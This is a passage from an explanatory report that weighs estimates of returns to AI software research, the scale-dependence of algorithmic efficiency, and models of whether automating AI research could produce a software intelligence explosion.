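These totals cover different improvements. The small-scale total multiplies the measured 7.9× by 9.6× from the literature, while the frontier total takes only a factor of two from the literature, for mixture-of-experts models. With only that factor of two, the small-scale gain would be 16×, or 1.3× a year, and the gap between the rates would be wider. Multiplying the frontier total by the missing 4.8× instead would raise it to about 16,000×, fairly close to the original 22,000×. The two big changes would still account for most of the gain, though their share would fall from 88% to 74%.

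### How much the experiments can bear

The extrapolation is the weakest part of this result. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, notes that the experiments ran from 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, and only to about 10^17 for LSTMs, so the paper extrapolates across roughly five orders of magnitude. Only the top row of the table is within the range where the team trained LSTMs. The final experiments took three days on eight older-generation chips, and Ho reports that the project was short of compute.

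Small changes in the fitted curves greatly change the estimated total gain at that distance. The first version of the paper estimated the total gain by 2023 at 6,930×, twice the current figure. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule accounted for most of the gain throughout.

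Tuning may also explain part of the gap, because many groups have spent years learning how to scale transformers and few have tried with LSTMs. The team set the learning rate separately for each size and checked that a two-layer LSTM did worse than their one-layer version. But they acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change the exponents. The paper cites a 2021 study of speech models that also found a steeper curve for transformers, but a 2022 study it cites found little difference between several designs, including a transformer-LSTM hybrid.

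A comment on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a LessWrong summary of the paper, also questions the figure for mixture-of-experts models. It argues that comparisons understate the gain unless each type of model gets its own best ratio of training text to parameters. The revised paper acknowledges that newer ways of scaling these models may also produce gains that grow with compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, another forum post, estimates the gain from all other changes to the core learning method since 2018 at "maybe 10×", but it relies heavily on the same paper and so provides little independent support.

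The experiments did not test better data. The paper cites a study in which most of the common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although the study claimed a tenfold gain for its own dataset. The experiments also left out post-training, whose largest gains came after 2023.

Ho therefore takes the result seriously but does not consider it settled. His main objection is that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026, when he was writing, even though training compute grew little. An old idea that helps more at larger scale cannot explain progress when scale barely changes. He thinks better data is a more convincing explanation for that period, but notes that it could itself steepen the curve. He also finds the paper's yearly rate well below his own guess of 10×.

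Growing scale also does not seem to explain all of the gains. Cunningham and colleagues find that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss falls about 2.5× a year. This figure cannot include gains from growing scale, because the target stayed the same, yet it is much higher than the paper's 1.5× for small models. The two figures are not fully comparable, since training time also falls when programs make better use of the chips. Even so, the GPT-2 figure shows that researchers can still make quick progress on a modest target.

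### When compute limits what algorithms can do

Cunningham and colleagues use a simple model to show what could happen if algorithms depended on scale. The usual assumption is that capability C is the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T:

C = A · T

They contrast this with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) · T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. While A is below T, the two equations give the same capability. Once A exceeds T, capability stays at T², and better algorithms add nothing until training compute catches up.

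Suppose T stays at 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000 in both models. Raising A further to 1,000 raises capability to 100,000 in the usual model, but capability stays at 10,000 in the alternative.

Analysts normally calculate efficiency as capability divided by training compute (C/T), which would mislead them here. With A at 1,000 and T at 100, measured efficiency is 100. If the developer then quadruples training compute to 400, capability becomes 400 × 400, or 160,000, and measured efficiency rises to 400. This gain requires no new research, because the larger run puts existing algorithms to use. Research that raised A from 100 to 1,000 while T was 100 would not have changed measured efficiency at the time.

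Cunningham and colleagues state that Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that the usual equation is wrong. Experiments ending at 10^18 FLOP cannot support a claim that strong, and Cunningham and colleagues also offer another explanation of the pattern, which is what economists call directed technical change. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected more compute and looked for them. If compute stopped growing, laboratories would have a reason to search for methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic groups already do.

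The two explanations have different implications for research productivity. If good ideas inherently need scale, a fixed supply of compute would sharply reduce what researchers can achieve. If researchers merely chose to look for ideas that need scale, the past record is a poor guide to how productive they would be with fixed compute. The rapid progress on GPT-2's loss supports the second explanation, but the researchers behind it could use ideas developed for much larger models.

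### Effect on productivity estimates

Measured efficiency growth depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that grow with the compute frontier but are otherwise identical. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises about 63% a year, according to the first version of the paper, but their efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays constant at 2×.

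Suppose measured efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so that r, the returns to research, is 1. If a factor of 1.63 in each year's gain comes from the growing advantage of an old design, current researchers contributed only a factor of 1.84. Their r is ln 1.84 / ln 3, or about 0.56, so crediting them with the whole gain nearly doubles their apparent returns.

The correction also affects the trend. If training runs stopped growing, measured efficiency in this example would rise 1.84× a year instead of 3×, even if researchers were as productive as before. Progress per unit of effort would appear to drop by 45% from one year to the next. Unusually fast growth in compute would make it appear to rise.

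Some estimates are more prone to this error than others. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted one equation with the same exponents to models from before and after the transformer, so their method counts any steepening of the curve as rising efficiency. Ho, Denain and colleagues took their slope from transformers alone, so it already includes the steeper curve, and only later changes to the slope could distort their result. Estimates that hold capability fixed avoid the error if the target level stays the same, but they measure efficiency gains only at that level.

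Existing models of AI systems doing their own research mostly leave out training compute as a source of efficiency, so Ho thinks they may greatly overstate what research effort achieves. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) is more cautious. It describes the finding as only weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to future progress, and as part of a plausible argument either for or against self-accelerating software progress.

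### New discoveries at each new scale

Larger training runs may also give researchers new improvements to find, because some methods work only at a scale that nobody could previously afford. The first people to reach that scale can find the easy improvements. Ho gives the example of reasoning training, which would plausibly have been wasted on a model the size of GPT-2 but became very important at the scale of GPT-5. This progress takes new research, unlike the growing value of an old design, so current researchers deserve credit for it. But it would be a mistake to expect them to keep up the pace without more compute.

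Suppose a team can improve efficiency at a continuous rate of 1.0 in its first year at a given scale, 0.5 in its second and 0.25 in its third. If it moves to a larger scale every year, its rate stays at 1.0 and its research productivity looks constant. An economist fitting the research equation would conclude that β is zero, even though ideas get harder to find at every scale. The team's rate will halve in the first year that compute stops growing.

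The two vision studies described earlier give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Efficiency doubled every 16 months in Hernandez and Brown's study, which held capability fixed, and every nine months in Erdil and Besiroglu's, which included larger and more capable models. If new discoveries at larger scales explained the whole difference, keeping scale fixed would multiply r by 9/16. The estimate for vision would fall from 1.44 to about 0.8, below the threshold for self-sustaining progress. However, the studies also used different models and methods, which could explain some or all of the gap.

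## How the estimates change with the assumptions

The choice of growth rates can change r much more than holding the scale of training runs fixed does. The table below divides three rates of efficiency growth by five rates of effort growth, all expressed as continuous rates. The efficiency rates are the small-scale result from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (1.5× a year), the most quoted figure (3×) and Anson Ho's guess (10×).

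The slowest-growing measure of effort is the number of all research and engineering staff in the sector, which grows by about 23% a year according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Two rows weight labour at 0.6 and experimental compute at 0.4, the split implied by Ryan Greenblatt's guess about a tenfold cut in compute.

| Measure of effort | Effort growth | r at 1.5× | r at 3× | r at 10× | Yearly fall in growth per unit of effort |
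|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff across the sector | 1.23× | 2.0 | 5.3 | 11 | 19% |
| Sector staff and experimental compute | 1.8× | 0.67 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 45% |
| Company staff, low estimate | 2× | 0.58 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 50% |
| Company staff (2.5×) and experimental compute | 2.8× | 0.39 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 64% |
| Company staff, high estimate | 3× | 0.37 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 67% |

Growth per unit of effort falls by between a fifth and two-thirds a year in every row, as it must whenever efficiency grows at a constant rate while effort rises. Research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, is therefore declining under every assumption in the table. To prevent the decline, efficiency growth would have to accelerate enough to keep pace with effort, as may have happened around 2024.

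Whether r exceeds 1 depends mostly on the annual rate, which varies by column. At 1.5× a year, r is below 1 in four of the five rows. At 3× it is at least 1 in every row, and at 10× it is above 2 in every row. The lowest value, 0.37, is slightly higher than the 0.32 for the American economy.

### Steady growth and surges

These ratios assume steady growth, and a surge in effort can bias them. Suppose that β and λ are both 1, so the true r is 1, and that effort has doubled every year for many years. Then a wave of investment multiplies effort by five in one year, after which effort goes back to doubling every year.

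| Year | Effort growth | Efficiency growth | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 2.0× | 1.00 |
| 2 (surge) | 5× | 2.7× | 0.62 |
| 3 | 2× | 2.8× | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2× | 2.3× | 1.20 |
| 5 | 2× | 2.1× | 1.09 |

Efficiency depends on all the effort accumulated so far, and a surge in effort takes time to make up most of that total. Returns would therefore look low if measured only in the surge year and high if measured only in the following year. Over all five years the ratio is 0.99. The leading companies have been expanding unusually fast since 2022, so a ratio based on those years alone could be too low.

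A delay between research and its results makes this worse. If efficiency responded to effort a year late, it would only double in the surge year, and the ratio would be 0.43. Under steady growth, a delay does not change the ratio, because last year's effort grew at the same rate as this year's. Some delay is certain in machine learning, because an idea's value is not known until a model using it has been trained, tested and released, which takes months.

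The two growth rates often come from different periods. The usual estimate of 3× a year for efficiency growth covers 2012 to 2023, while the two- to threefold growth in company staff covers 2022 to 2025. The number of authors in deep-learning vision grew about 1.9× a year between 2012 and 2022. If total effort grew at that rate too, r for that decade would be 1.7 rather than the 1.0 from the recent staff figures.

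### Adjusting r up and down

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, based their rate of efficiency growth on two estimates for language models. The compute needed for training halved about every eight months, which they consider too slow because it leaves out post-training. The number of words a customer could buy per dollar at equal performance doubled about every 3.6 months, which they consider too fast because chips also got cheaper and profit margins shrank. They settled on a doubling every six months, or 4× a year, for both training and running a model. That gives an r of 2.0 if effort doubles every year and 1.3 if it triples. Tadepalli puts their range for r at 1 to 4.

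They relied mainly on language models because these are the most likely basis for AI systems that do research. The estimates would have been different for other fields. Training efficiency doubled about every 15 to 16 months in image recognition, every four to six months in translation, and every 25 days for the video game Dota. Among algorithms of all kinds, nearly half of the classes hardly improved over several decades.

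In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated what r would be if AI systems took over the research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. They started with the estimate for vision and adjusted it in five steps.

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Vision models, efficiency growth against authors | 1.4 |
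| Doubled | More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Raised by about 45% | The vision figure leaves out post-training | 4 |
| Cut by a quarter | Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Multiplied by 9/16 | Researchers would reach no new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Cut by 0.5 | Returns fall as software nears its physical limits | 1.2 |

The final value of r is close to the starting one only because large corrections in opposite directions nearly cancel. Without the doubling for capability, which rests on small experiments and studies of human productivity, r would end at 0.6. Without the correction for the scale of hardware, it would end at about 2.1. Davidson and Houlden's range for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a log scale, which puts the probability that r is above 1 at about 58%. After also counting the initial speed-up from automation, they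 guess there is a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years.

Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, made two corrections to estimates of this kind. He argued that estimates based on efficiency growth of 3× a year are too low because the true rate is nearer 10×. He expected this correction to raise r several-fold, but if the growth rate of effort is unchanged, it raises r only by a factor of ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1. His second correction, for gains that come from scale, lowers r.

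The two corrections cancel only if scale accounts for a large share of the progress. If scale contributes 1.63× a year, the figure derived earlier from the growing advantage of transformers, then annual progress falls from 10× to 6.1×, and r with tripling effort falls from 2.1 to 1.65. Scale would have to contribute 3.3× a year to bring r back to 1. Ho nevertheless concluded that a software-driven explosion is less likely than he had thought, because he expects the need for more compute to be a strong constraint. He still gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year.

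### When returns are not constant

The research equation is a power law, so each doubling of efficiency makes further growth harder by the same proportion, however efficient software already is. In their last adjustment, Davidson and Houlden instead assume that software will reach its physical limits after about ten more tenfold improvements, and that r falls by 0.17 with each one, from 1.7 to zero.

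If r falls in this way, a starting value slightly above 1 leads to much less acceleration than it would if r stayed constant. Starting from 1.2, r reaches 1 after efficiency has improved about 15-fold, and from then on progress made by AI systems alone would slow down. Starting from 1.7, r would reach 1 only after a 13,000-fold improvement. The historical data are little help in choosing between a straight-line decline and a constant r, because the two would have looked similar over the few factors of ten that the data cover.

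Cunningham and colleagues describe another way for returns to change. Training a model involves several processes, and AI may help with only some of them. If their compute costs add up, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiencies of the parts:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose both parts begin with an efficiency of 1, so A is 0.5. If AI systems make the second part ten times as efficient, A rises to 0.91, a gain of 1.8×. If they make it a thousand times as efficient, the gain is just under 2×. A single part can also have its own limit. For example, a program that uses a chip's arithmetic units at 50% of their capacity can improve by a factor of two at most. In either case, progress is fast at first and then stalls, and a power law fitted to the fast period would give an r that is far too high.

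### Why the threshold is 1

The threshold matters if AI systems do the research, because better software then supplies more researchers. Epoch AI shows this with a simple case. Let A be the amount of research work that AI systems can do with a given amount of computation, and let c be the fixed stock of computing power they run on. Research effort is then I = cA, and the research equation becomes

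(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β (r above 1), growth speeds up as A rises. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. With β at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, r is 1.2 and each doubling of A takes about 7% less time than the one before. All the doubling times then add up to 15 times the first, so if the first doubling took eight months, A would become infinite in the equation after ten years. Raising λ to 1 makes r 2 and cuts the total to 27 months. Something would stop the process long before infinity, but the acceleration is much weaker when r is barely above 1.

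Epoch AI cautions that the model treats thinking as the only input, although research may also need experiments that take nearly as many resources even with better software. It also notes that A should measure how much work an AI model does with a given amount of computation when it runs. Neither the vision data nor the reinforcement learning data measure this, so their values of r don't fit the equation exactly.

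### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues dropped the assumption that AI does all the research. They asked whether AI progress would accelerate if people, chips and data all stayed fixed, and found that it would if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

r × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of ln A) > 1

Each quantity describes one step in a loop. More research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, higher efficiency raises capability, and greater capability adds to research effort. They set r at ln 3 / ln 3, or 1, because efficiency and effort both triple each year. For the effect of efficiency on capability, they used 6.5, the slope they found for models' ECI scores against the logarithm of their training compute. This assumes that better algorithms and more compute raise capability in the same way, which is doubtful if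 algorithms depend on scale.

If research effort rises by 1%, efficiency eventually rises by 1% and the ECI by 0.065 points. The process sustains itself only if those 0.065 points raise research effort by at least another 1%, so the threshold is about a 15% increase in research effort per ECI point. A developer would meet it if upgrading from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8, a gain of one point, made its whole research effort 15% more productive.

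Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. The evidence on whether the older model sped up engineers at all was inconclusive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold speed-up, which works out to about 9% per point over the 16 points, below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, though it appears to be strengthening.

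Their 15% depends on r, which is very uncertain, but it is less sensitive to the assumptions than r is. A lower slope between compute and capability raises r, because it leaves more progress for better methods to explain, but it also reduces the ECI points that each improvement is worth. The table shows the condition applied to the three pairs of estimates from Ho, Denain and colleagues, assuming that effort triples each year and converting their scale to ECI points.

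| Slope k | Efficiency growth per year | r | ECI points per unit of ln A | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 20× | 2.7 | 2.9 | 13% |
| 0.168 | 6× | 1.6 | 4.0 | 15% |
| 0.22 | 2.7× | 0.9 | 5.2 | 21% |

r varies by a factor of three and the threshold by much less. What they have in common is the number of ECI points a year that compute does not explain, which the benchmarks pin down fairly well. Any study that combines one group's slope with another group's efficiency growth loses this protection. The growth of effort matters more. If it doubles each year instead of tripling, the 15% in the middle row becomes 9.7%, barely above the estimated 9%.

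The 9% is probably too high, because the fourfold figure is likely an overestimate and covers only human work. If labour has a weight of one-third, total research effort rises by about 3% per point.

On the other hand, an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. If staff had gone from working twice as fast to four times as fast over the last four points, the gain would have been 17% per point before allowing for labour's weight. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their calculation also leaves out the revenue from better models, which pays for more chips. That loop could produce an acceleration even where the research loop alone would not.

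### Separating efficiency from capability

Tadepalli objects that all these calculations use a single number for the level of technology, which implies that enough copies of a weak AI system can replace any strong researcher. By the same logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

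His model therefore splits research into many necessary tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. He assumes that the tasks are imperfect substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, even an unlimited supply of AI labour multiplies total research by no more than about six, because people still have to do the rest. At 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370. But if capability grows and efficiency doesn't, the same stock of AI labour has to cover more tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and faster progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other.

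Tadepalli pooled four estimates of efficiency growth, giving half the weight to the fall in compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. The pooled estimate is a continuous rate of 0.92 a year. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86, the growth rate of staff at leading laboratories, gives returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Counting experimental compute as part of effort raises the denominator to 1.15 and lowers the returns to 0.80.

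Tadepalli uses a new test for capability. METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. He then estimated how much research work consists of long tasks, and found that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting capability returns are 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The 60% estimate is based on only 15 tasks, all of which took people more than four hours. Starting the fit at one hour instead, with 27 tasks, lowers the estimate to about 30% and the returns to 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks.

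Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of the inputs from their plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws, and knowing its growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

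The model does not include experimental compute as a bottleneck, and it never allows research to become fully automated. It also assumes steady growth but combines staff figures since late 2022 with efficiency figures for April 2024 to November 2025.

### Three readings of the evidence

The best argument that returns in machine learning are unusually high is that estimates of r are higher for software than for everything else. Tadepalli collected published estimates for software, and their central values all lie between 0.8 and 4, compared with 0.32 for the economy. Ho and Whitfill estimate 1.89 for language models, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21. Recent hiring surges would bias these estimates downwards, and efficiency growth of 10× a year would raise them further. However, the estimates are not independent, since three of them rely on the same vision data.

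One argument that returns are falling as they do elsewhere is that growth per unit of effort declines each year in every row of the first table. The best-measured program, Stockfish, has a clearly positive β, and dividing growth rates overstated its r by a factor of 2.9. Correcting for an error of the same size would lower the r of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use to 0.34, almost exactly the economy's value. A young field with easy discoveries and growing compute would look productive for a decade and then resemble other fields. The weakness of this argument is that its correction comes from chess, where the conversion from ratings to efficiency is uncertain by a similar factor.

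The third reading is that the data are insufficient to settle the question. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that existing claims rest on weak data and misspecified models, and that the evidence for r above 1 is suggestive but highly uncertain. They recommend targeted experiments instead. One reader replied that it would be better to study what prevents AI systems from doing real research tasks, such as their need for large amounts of data and their difficulty in learning as they work.

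Distinguishing an r of 0.8 from an r of 1.2 would take more precise estimates of efficiency growth than existing methods have given, which supports Ho and Whitfill. If effort triples every year, the two values correspond to efficiency growth of 2.4× and 3.7× a year, but different methods applied to the same models have given estimates from 2.7× to 20×.
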